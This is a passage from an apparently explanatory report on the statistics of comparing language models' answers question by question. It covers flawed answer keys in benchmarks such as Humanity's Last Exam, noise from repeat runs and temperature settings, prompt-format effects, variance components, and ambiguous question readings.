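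A split may therefore show only which model relies on a clue. Suppose the premise is that a man is asleep on a bench, and the hypothesis, which follows from it, is that the man is not running. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will get this wrong every time, while a model that compares the two sentences will get it right. The models really do differ in how well they reason, but they do not hold different views about the man.

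Filtering out easy questions increases the share of questions with misleading clues, because many of the easy ones have clues that point to the right answer. Phang and colleagues suggest this is one reason weak models sometimes scored below chance on sets that weak adversaries had filtered.

Having AI write the questions does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) applied the test to examples written by language models and also found giveaway clues. Classifiers trained on one model's examples worked much better on other models' examples than on the human-written SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar clues. Evaluators can adapt the test to questions that split models by removing the information needed to answer and asking again. If a model still gives the same answer with the same confidence, it may not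 have used that information the first time.

### How wrong answer keys survive

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. A benchmark that accepts only questions that models fail will therefore accept nearly every question with a wrong key, unless a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025, used this kind of filter. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, says the organisers collected more than 70,000 trial questions and selected 13,000 for expert review. If 4% of the 70,000 had wrong answer keys and models failed all of those, 2,800 flawed questions would have passed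 the filter, equal to 22% of the 13,000. The 4% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how filtering could turn a modest error rate into a serious one.

Expert review could have caught these errors, but the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports on a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. Using human experts and AI analysis, FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

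Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who created the exam, ran their own check in response. The revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that experts disagreed with the answers to about 18% of questions in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from how many experts have to object. An expert's objection also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, particularly in fields where the evidence is mixed.

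The errors extended beyond biology and chemistry to physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's multi-step physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Its researchers dropped a further 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions. Some of these were ill-posed or contradicted themselves, and three described imaginary universes too loosely to have a unique answer.

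The exam now has a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted it in place of the original in October 2026.

Filtering may not have caused all of these errors, because difficult questions are also harder to write and check. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians, also had a high error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. To separate the effect of filtering from that of difficulty, an auditor of Humanity's Last Exam would need to compare the error rates of accepted questions and equally difficult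 rejected ones.

A physics benchmark from October 2026 shows how filtering could have gone wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts and deliberately kept those that AI could solve. At first, the best system, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have failed several of them. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right in every one of those cases. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Every other system also failed the one problem that Astra missed, and the researchers say that the problem's solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt".

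If Chandra and colleagues had instead kept only the problems that Astra appeared to fail, their benchmark would have consisted of several problems with wrong answer keys and one trick question. Every model that gave the right answers would have scored close to zero.

Correcting an answer key only when a favoured model disagrees with it can introduce bias, because errors that the model shares with the key go unnoticed. This bias is unlikely to matter much here, since most of the answers were numbers that a model could hardly match by luck. It could matter a lot on a multiple-choice test, so evaluators should also check a sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree.

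### The case for searching anyway

Human judgments are slow and expensive, and most questions can't be used to tell which of two models is better because both answer them equally well. Random samples can also miss rare differences. If two models differ on one question in 200, a random sample of 100 questions has a 61% chance of including none on which they differ. Software can compare the models' answers to all 30,000 questions in a pool and find the about 150 on which they differ before people judge any answers.

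Feng and colleagues tested whether the questions found this way give a sensible ranking. They ranked seven models on mathematics, using ten selected problems for each pair, and compared this with the models' ranking by accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The two rankings matched except that the bottom two models swapped places. When the researchers chose the problems at random, OpenChat-3.5 came fifth instead of second.

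Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, found a smaller benefit in machine translation. They tested several ways to select texts for human evaluation, such as choosing those whose translations differed most from each other or received the most varied scores from automatic metrics. These methods could match the results of random sampling with about 70% as many human judgments. Choosing texts with the most varied translations worked best, while choosing by metric scores was only slightly better than the range of results from random samples.

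Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, report a much larger saving. They compared ten reward models, which score chatbots' responses and are used in training to steer chatbots towards responses that people prefer. The researchers took 1,000 prompts with five responses each, which makes 10,000 possible pairs of responses. For reward models *A* and *B*, they picked the pairs of responses with the largest value of

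|[*s*_A(1) − *s*_A(2)] − [*s*_B(1) − *s*_B(2)]|

where *s*_A(1) is the score that *A* gives to the first response, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If *A* scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.3 while *B* scores them 0.4 and 0.8, the result is |0.6 − (−0.4)| = 1.0. Ten pairs of responses for each of the 45 pairs of reward models made 450 comparisons, 95.5% fewer than judging all 10,000. But most evaluators would not judge all 10,000 anyway. Zouhar and colleagues' comparison with a random sample is a fairer measure of what selection saves.

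The judge was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to choose one response rather than declare a tie. The resulting ranking was quite different from the one on RewardBench 2, an established benchmark. When Luo and colleagues repeated the process five times with new samples of prompts and chatbots, most reward models kept the same rank or moved by one place. Random selection gave much less consistent rankings.

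This is consistent with the unstable rankings Phang and colleagues found. Their rankings changed when they changed the adversary, whereas Luo and colleagues kept the same ten competitors and changed the sample. Discrepancy competition also treats the competitors more evenly, because each reward model is paired with every other one and none is the sole target.

The scores from such a competition are relative, although Luo and colleagues describe them as measuring "absolute reliability on contentious samples". When two reward models prefer opposite responses and the judge must choose one, exactly one model agrees with the judge. The average agreement must therefore be 50%, however good or bad the models are. The ten published figures average 49.9%, ranging from 91.6% for the top model to 24.9% for the bottom one. The judge sided against the bottom model in most of its sharpest disagreements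 with its rivals, but that model could still be right about the great majority of ordinary responses.

The judge's preferences may also affect the ranking. In one case that Luo and colleagues present as a failure, two responses explained what would happen if a lemming jumped off a cliff. Both correctly said that lemmings don't commit mass suicide and that a 1958 Disney film had spread the myth. A reward model preferred the shorter response and the judge preferred the longer one, but neither choice was clearly an error. Such cases are probably a minority, because the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 selected pairs. That would be unlikely if most pairs had no clearly better response.

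### Why selected gaps shrink

A search for large gaps also selects for random noise. Suppose two models answer with probabilities, and the gap between their recorded answers is the sum of a true gap and noise from the particular runs. The largest recorded gaps will tend to be those where the noise pushed the answers apart. On a second try, the noise is as likely to push them together as apart, so the gap will usually be smaller, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

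If the true gaps and the noise are independent and both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true gap is

expected true gap = recorded gap × *V*_true / (*V*_true + *V*_noise)

where *V*_true and *V*_noise are the variances of the true gaps and the noise. If these are equal, the expected true gap is half of the recorded one. An item that the evaluator selected for a gap of 0.40, such as 70% against 30%, has an expected true gap of 0.20.

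That is only an average, and individual items vary around it. If the true gaps and the noise each have a standard deviation of 0.15, the true gap behind a recorded 0.40 will usually lie between about 0 and 0.4. In that case, there is a 3% chance that the model with the higher recorded answer actually has the lower true answer.

Noise is often smaller than in this example. In the cancer-trial forecasts described earlier, a 40-point gap between most models would hardly shrink, but a gap with DeepSeek could disappear.

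Averaging several runs before selecting reduces the problem. With four runs per model, the variance of the noise falls to a quarter, and the expected true gap in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.32. Some shrinkage remains, so the evaluator should use one set of runs to choose the split items and a fresh set to measure them. The noise in the fresh runs did not influence the selection, so those runs give the true gap on average.

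The evaluator has to include every selected item in that second measurement, even those where the gap has vanished. Dropping them and averaging the rest would select for luck again, and the evaluator would need a third set of runs to get an unbiased figure. Publishing the number of questions searched also helps, since 72 splits are 7.2% of a pool of 1,000 but only 0.24% of a pool of 30,000.

Rerunning the models can't reveal a flawed question, because a wrong answer key stays wrong and an ambiguous word may split the models the same way again. Someone has to read the questions that split the models, ideally without knowing which model gave which answer. In the example at the start of this section, a careful reader would have to check only 72 questions to find 24 of the 40 flawed ones. The other 16 are among the 928 questions on which the models agreed, and the evaluator can estimate their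 number by checking a random sample of the 928.

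## How much of a split comes from chance, prompt wording and answer format?

Rerunning a model or rewording its prompt often changes many of its individual answers but barely changes its average score. A split is a difference between models' answers to the same question, so a stable average doesn't show that a particular split will last. To check that, evaluators have to rerun and reword the questions on which the models disagree.

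### Measuring a model against itself

Suppose two models each answer the measles question five times with the same prompt.

| | Forecasts | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62%, 70%, 66%, 74%, 68% | 68% | 4.5 points |
| Model B | 38%, 44%, 40%, 36%, 42% | 40% | 3.2 points |

The standard deviation is the model's noise floor on this question. Its square, the variance, is

*s*² = Σᵣ(*y*ᵣ − *ȳ*)² / (*R* − 1)

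where *y*ᵣ is the answer on run *r*, *ȳ* is the mean answer and *R* is the number of runs. The variances here are 20 and 10. The gap between the means is 28 points, with a standard error of √(20/5 + 10/5) ≈ 2.4 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. If the evaluator had run each model only once, the standard error would have been √(20 + 10) ≈ 5.5 points, and a gap of 10 points could have been luck.

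When noise is estimated from five runs, its true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If the noise is similar on every question, averaging the variances over 50 questions reduces the margin of error to about 10%. But the noise often differs between questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, cites evidence that the variation left at temperature 0 comes from the few items on which two options are nearly tied for a model. A pooled estimate would be too low for those items and too high for the rest, so evaluators should rerun each split item and estimate its noise separately.

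When the answers are labels, the noise floor is how often two runs of the same model disagree. If a model answers True 80% of the time and False 20% of the time, two of its runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Two models that both answer at these rates will also split 32% of the time, so only a higher rate would suggest that the models differ.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this kind of variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. An evaluator interested in one particular question needs to measure only prediction noise, while one who wants to know which model is better in general needs to measure both. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging several answers to each question can make a comparison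 much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested once on separate samples of questions would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using the same questions for both models and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

Repeat runs are useful only if the model generates a new answer each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 scores from AI judges, which are models that grade other models' responses. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service that passed on the requests had saved the earlier replies and returned them. The judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent if Anand had not logged an identifier for each response. Anand also audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation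 had been run more than once.

### What temperature zero hides

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 and run each question once. This hides a model's uncertainty and can make two nearly identical models disagree on every run, as in Goel and colleagues' example, where one model gives an answer a 49% probability and the other gives it 51%.

*GYROval* (2026) cites Miller's calculations of how running a model at temperature 0 can distort true-or-false test results. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging many runs at normal temperature gives each question a score close to that chance, and the scores have a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, each score becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. If the model is right more often than not, its average score can also rise, for example from 2/3 to 3/4, because a question it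 would get right 60% of the time now counts as always right.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that when a model reasons at length before answering, temperature 0 can also commit it to an early step that leads away from its usual answer. Averaging several runs at normal temperature gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer.

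Temperature 0 also doesn't remove the rounding differences described earlier. According to *GYROval*, Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The differences disappeared when the company stopped the arithmetic from depending on how many requests the server was handling. This fix slows the software, and users of commercial models generally can't apply it.

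Some models ignore the temperature setting without warning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, quotes DeepSeek's documentation, which says its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but the setting has no effect. When the researcher sent the same question twice at temperature 0, the model gave the same final answer but different working.

How much these differences matter depends on the task and on what the evaluator measures. *MemCode* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini six times at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions that test long-term memory. The best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. More than 13 answers may have changed between those runs, because a newly correct answer cancels a newly wrong one in the total.

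*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) looked at individual answers instead. Four models had to identify the faulty lines in computer programs, with 13 runs at temperature 0. Depending on the model, the chosen lines changed at least once in 42% to 65% of cases in one dataset and 71% to 87% in another. These figures are high partly because there were 13 chances to differ and adding a single line counted as a change. In the second dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 both varied on about 80% of cases, but Gemini averaged 1.8 different answers per case and DeepSeek averaged 5.5.

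Raising the temperature reduces consistency much more in some models than in others. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), Mistral Large's consistency across three runs fell from 0.91 at temperature 0 to 0.61 at temperature 1.5 on one task, while GPT models remained stable. Evaluators therefore need to measure each model's run-to-run variation separately, at the settings they plan to use.

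### Wording, format and answer extraction

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which reported that formatting alone could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. The 2025 paper itself found a 30-point change from replacing the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found large differences in accuracy between paraphrases of the same prompt and urged evaluators to use several prompts.

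In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models' answers were really so unstable or whether the scoring made them look that way. In one of their examples, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels and how the model had to state its answer. For example, one asked for the reply "I have chosen option [choice]" and another ended with "Response:".

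The researchers compared two ways of scoring answers. The older method, for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and records the most probable one. This can go wrong if the model would normally begin its reply with other words, because it may then give every option a low probability, and small differences between these determine which answer is recorded. In the newer method, the model writes a reply and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it matches the correct answer.

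The scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge. Under the older scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a model judged the answers. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between the rankings produced by different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Scoring made little difference on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because the older script already recognised different ways of writing the same answer.

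Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. Their results for two older models support this. For example, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat also fell, from 0.14 to 0.02. But on the multiple-choice tests they changed both the way models answered and the way answers were graded, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The improvement was also smaller on GPQA, the expert-level science test, where the correlation between rankings of the same four open-weight models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The researchers' figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, and a wider range of ability makes a ranking easier to reproduce.

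Answer extraction is also easier to fix than a model's reaction to wording. Chen's faulty script, described earlier, changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 points though its replies stayed the same. Evaluators can save the full replies, read those for every split item and correct the recorded answers without running the models again.

The format can also affect the answer itself. Anand found that when AI judges compared two responses, a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often if its response came first. In another test, the judges scored responses to the same questions in two ways. Differences between the chatbots accounted for 4.8% of the variation in scores when the judges used a general 0–5 scale, and 8.4% when they used the benchmark's own instructions, with a 1–10 scale and reference answers. An evaluator who suspects that the format caused a split should therefore test both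 models in every format, and in both orders when they compare two options.

### Stable scores can hide changed answers

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also took one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates and had three students mark each reply as correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
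|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2 | 52% |

The 52% figure for GPQA could arise even if any one rewording rarely changed the result. If each template independently had a 5% chance of producing an unusual result, only 54% of questions would have the same result under all 12. However, the figures don't count when the model switches from one wrong option to another. With 50 questions, the margin of error on the GPQA figure is about 14 percentage points. The researchers used temperature 0 but reported no repeat runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance rather than wording.

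Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a sharper contrast between stable scores and unstable answers when they shuffled the order of the options in Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Llama-2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed near 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but the model changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was just as accurate and changed its answer on only 31%.

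If these two models split on a Med-HALT question, Llama-2's answer would often depend on the order of the options, so it would make little sense to say that the model held a different view of the patient. However, Ganesh and colleagues recorded the option whose text had the highest probability under the model, which resembles the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. Better scoring might make the answers more stable, and newer models that know more medicine would probably guess less often.

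Repeating a prompt can't show how much the answer depends on its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from the same experimental results. Two similar prompts each produced highly stable lists when repeated, but the overlap between the two prompts' lists ranged from almost complete to minimal, depending on the model. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may have been a reasonable response to different instructions.

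*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much replies vary from chance and from prompt wording at temperature 0. The share of distinct replies from GPT-4o-mini was 24% when the researchers repeated a prompt exactly and 57% when they altered it slightly. For a small Llama model, the figures were 9% and 27%. These figures overstate disagreement because two replies can differ in wording and still give the same answer.

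### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each source. Researchers originally used it to learn, for example, how much a pupil's mark depended on the examiner and the task. For AI models, the answer to item *i* from model *m* with prompt *p* on run *r* is

*y* = *μ* + *I*ᵢ + *M*ₘ + *P*ₚ + (*IM*)ᵢₘ + (*IP*)ᵢₚ + (*MP*)ₘₚ + (*IMP*)ᵢₘₚ + *e*

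where *μ* is the overall average, *e* is the variation between runs and each other term is a departure from the average. The variance of each term is its variance component.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Item (*I*) | Every model gives measles a higher probability than another event |
| Model (*M*) | One model's forecasts are 5 points higher on every question |
| Prompt (*P*) | One wording raises every forecast from every model |
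| Item by model (*IM*) | One model is especially high on measles, whatever the wording |
| Item by prompt (*IP*) | One wording raises every model's forecast for measles but not for other events |
| Model by prompt (*MP*) | One wording raises one model's forecasts on every question |
| Item by model by prompt (*IMP*) | One wording raises one model's forecast for measles only |
| Run (*e*) | A model gives another forecast when nothing has changed |

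The item-by-model component is the closest to substantive disagreement. The item component measures how answers vary from question to question in ways the models share. The model component may reflect a habit of using higher or lower numbers, but it could also be a real difference in outlook, so evaluators should report it separately. The item-by-model component still includes some artifacts. If one model always misreads a question or has older information about it, the resulting gap will persist across rewordings and repeat runs.

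To estimate this component, an evaluator needs several prompts and several runs. Anand writes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". With one prompt and one run, each model gives a single answer to each question, and that answer combines the item-by-model effect, the model's reaction to the prompt and random variation in the run. No calculation can separate the three afterwards.

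Suppose forecasts lie between 0 and 1 and a pilot study gives these variance components: 0.010 for item by model, 0.006 for item by model by prompt, and 0.004 for runs. After the evaluator removes differences that affect all questions or all models, the share of the remaining variation that is stable is

stable share = *V*ᵢₘ / [*V*ᵢₘ + *V*ᵢₘₚ/*n*ₚ + *V*ₑ/(*n*ₚ*n*ᵣ)]

where *n*ₚ is the number of prompts and *n*ᵣ is the number of runs for each prompt. With one prompt and one run, this is 0.010 / 0.020 = 50%. With five prompts and four runs each, it is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0012 + 0.0002) = 88%.

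| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Answers per model and question | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 62% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 88% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 95% |

Averaging 20 runs of one prompt removes almost all of the chance variation but none of the effect of that prompt's wording. Running 20 prompts once each gives the most stable average, but doesn't show whether the variation comes from wording or chance. Running five prompts four times each lets the evaluator estimate both.

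The evaluator would find the components from the pilot study by subtraction. The variance between repeat runs gives the run component, 0.004. The evaluator then averages the four runs of each prompt for each model and question, and removes the effects that the models share or that apply to every question. The resulting averages should have a variance of 0.006 + 0.004/4 = 0.007 between prompts, and subtracting the 0.001 due to runs leaves the prompt effect, 0.006. Averaging over all five prompts leaves a variance of 0.0114, and subtracting 0.007/5 = 0.0014 gives the item-by-model component, 0.010.

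The design also affects how large a gap must be to count as convincing. With one prompt and one run, the gap between two models would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.010) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, from wording and chance alone. With five prompts and four runs, this falls to about 5 points, so a 20-point gap that would be unremarkable with a single prompt and run is strong evidence of a stable difference.

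Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used simulated data to show how misleading repeat runs can be. In the simulation, three models scored 120 written requests from language learners, using four versions of the same instructions. Repeat runs of a single model and prompt agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But when Kishore also counted differences between models and prompts as error, the reliability of a single score was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while two prompts with two models raised it to 0.88 with only four answers.

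Kishore treats item-by-model variation as error because the aim is a score that any capable model would give, whereas a study of disagreement aims to measure that variation. Kishore's advice on prompts applies to both kinds of study. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings that vary irrelevant features, such as the order of the instructions, and suggests that two experts check that they all mean the same thing. A rewording that adds a criterion would be a new question, while near-identical wordings would make the models look more stable than they are.

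Prompt wording often appears to have little effect on average scores. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found that average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The item-by-model component accounted for 10.5% of the variance of the overall average, and all the prompt components together for 2.7%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which had models assess classroom transcripts, also found that prompts mattered little compared with other sources of variation. But Messing's percentages don't apply to a single answer, because averaging over many questions and runs removes most of the chance variation, which Messing describes as large for individual items.

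A prompt can create a split if it affects models differently, but not if it moves them all in the same direction, however large its effect. In a safety test, Messing found that the average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while differences in how the three AI judges reacted to the wording accounted for 12.4%.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), two more recent models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted how people would answer survey questions. Changes to the prompt left 80% to 95% of the most common predictions unchanged. But on one question, giving people's incomes as a range moved GPT-5.4-mini's overall distribution of answers further from the real one and Claude's closer to it. An evaluator who used only one of these prompts could mistake part of the prompt's effect for a stable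 difference between the models.

### Seven models read the same earnings calls

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) applied variance components to earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with financial analysts. Seven models from different developers scored the managers' answers from 1,946 calls held by large American companies in 2024. They scored each text on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and integrity. All the models received the same text and instructions, had no web access and ran at temperature 0.

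The researchers divided the variation in scores into three parts. The transcript component covers differences between calls that the models agree on. The provider component covers the tendency of some models to give consistently higher or lower scores than others. The residual covers everything else, including one model giving an unusually high score to a particular call.

| Measure | Average rank correlation between models | Transcript | Provider | Residual |
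|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Political risk | 0.52 | 47.9% | 4.9% | 47.2% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.52 | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% |

Only about a third of the variation came from differences between texts that the models agreed on. The rest was disagreement, which took a different form on each measure. On uncertainty, the models used very different parts of the scale but ranked the calls fairly similarly. A researcher who needs only the ranking can correct for this by rescaling each model's scores. On political risk, nearly half of the variation was in the residual, so rescaling would leave most of the disagreement in place.

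Boustanifar and Mansouri requested 177,086 scores, one for each combination of model, measure and call. The 32.2% residual therefore combines stable differences in how models judge particular calls with chance and reactions to the prompt. Temperature 0 probably kept the chance part small, but they used only one prompt per measure, so the effect of wording can't be estimated. The 32.2% is best read as an upper limit on the item-by-model component. If half of it were stable, as in the worked example with one prompt and one run, that component would be about 16%.

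The models agreed least on the specificity ratio, the measure with the most explicit rules. Each model had to count names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, then divide the count by the total number of words. The median count of these items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models' word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. According to its own output, DeepSeek's model estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. Substituting the correct word counts raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement was therefore bad arithmetic, which evaluators can avoid by using ordinary software to do the counting.

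The researchers also tested whether the models disagreed because the managers had been unclear. If so, analysts and investors might also disagree about the same calls. But disagreement between models did not predict the spread or accuracy of analysts' later forecasts, or trading volume, the gap between buying and selling prices, or share price volatility. This fits the researchers' view that much of the disagreement comes from the models. The evidence is limited because they averaged disagreement over all 13 measures, and confusion about a company's prospects could be hard to detect in an average that also includes teamwork, respect and miscounted words.

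The choice of model could change the conclusions of a financial study. Estimates of the relationship between climate-risk scores and share returns around the call ranged from negative to positive across models, and only the scores from Qwen, Alibaba's model, gave a statistically significant result. Sentiment scores were positively related to returns for every model, although the size of the estimate varied.

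In November 2025 the researchers chose the original models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, for their low cost. To see whether newer models agree more, they rescored 250 of the calls with two models from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The correlation between these two was higher than between the older models from the same two companies, rising from 0.37 to 0.61 on the specificity ratio, from 0.68 to 0.73 on how clearly managers answered, and from 0.91 to 0.92 on sentiment. The newer models counted words much more accurately, which explains part of the improvement on the specificity ratio.

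Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how models apply the instructions. In a November 2024 call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed the possible effects of tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0, on the grounds that they did not indicate significant political risk. Boustanifar and Mansouri attribute the gap to different implicit definitions of political risk. But their prompt listed tariffs as an example of political risk and reserved a score of 0 for texts that mentioned none. Qwen's score therefore looks more like a failure to follow the instructions than a defensible alternative reading.

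## Are the models answering the same question?

If two models interpret an ambiguous term in a question differently, they can give different answers on every run and under every rewording that keeps the term. A *reading* is one defensible interpretation of a question. To find out whether the models disagree about the world, an evaluator has to determine separately which reading each model uses and what answer it gives under each reading.

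### Answers as mixtures of readings

Take the two readings of the measles question described earlier. Reading A counts every case that began by December 31, and reading B counts only those that the CDC has published by then. A model that is unsure which one the evaluator means can give an answer that mixes the two:

*p* = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ*q*ᵣ

Here *q*ᵣ is the model's probability of a yes under reading *r*, and *w*ᵣ is the weight it gives to that reading. The weights add up to 1. Suppose two models have these weights and probabilities:

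| | Weight on A | Probability under A | Weight on B | Probability under B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The answers are 35 points apart, but the models expect exactly the same thing under each reading. They have no disagreement about measles.

Most real gaps will be partly about the reading and partly about the world. The following formula splits a gap into those two parts:

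*p*₁ − *p*₂ = Σᵣ (*w*₁ᵣ − *w*₂ᵣ) *q̄*ᵣ + Σᵣ *w̄*ᵣ (*q*₁ᵣ − *q*₂ᵣ)

where *q̄*ᵣ and *w̄*ᵣ are the averages of the two models' probabilities and weights. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from the weights, and the second is the part that comes from the probabilities. In the table, the first sum is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35 and the second is 0.

Now suppose that Model 1 gives 0.8 under reading A and Model 2 gives 0.6, with everything else unchanged. Their answers become 0.74 and 0.28, a gap of 46 points. The difference in weights still accounts for 35 of those points, and a real difference over measles accounts for the other 0.55 × 0.2 = 11. Using the averages treats the models evenly. The real difference would appear to be 18 points with Model 1's weights alone and 4 points with Model 2's.

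The two parts can also cancel. Suppose Model 1 considers only reading A and answers 70%, while Model 2 considers only reading B and also answers 70%. If asked about the other reading, Model 1 would give 20% for B and Model 2 would give 90% for A. The difference in weights moves the answers 35 points apart, and the difference in probabilities moves them 35 points back together. An evaluator who examines only split items would miss this disagreement.

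When a question has two readings, an evaluator can estimate the weight a model gives each one by asking about them separately. If a model answers 65% to the original question, 70% under A and 20% under B, its weight on A is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.9. The estimate is unreliable when the probabilities under A and B are close together, but then the choice of reading hardly affects the answer. If the result is well below 0 or above 1, the model is probably using a reading the evaluator hasn't thought of, or reacting to some other feature of the new wording.

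Some models may settle on one reading in each run instead of mixing readings. Their answers will then cluster around 70% and 20%, and an average of 65% will match none of them, so it helps to look at the individual runs before averaging them.

### Dollars or shares?

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found this kind of clustering among AI research agents. Gao and Xiao gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One hundred copies ran on Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Opus 4.6, and none could see the others' work. The six questions they were asked included "Did daily trading volume change over time?"

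Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found that volume fell about 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because the fund's price rose steeply over the decade. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points.

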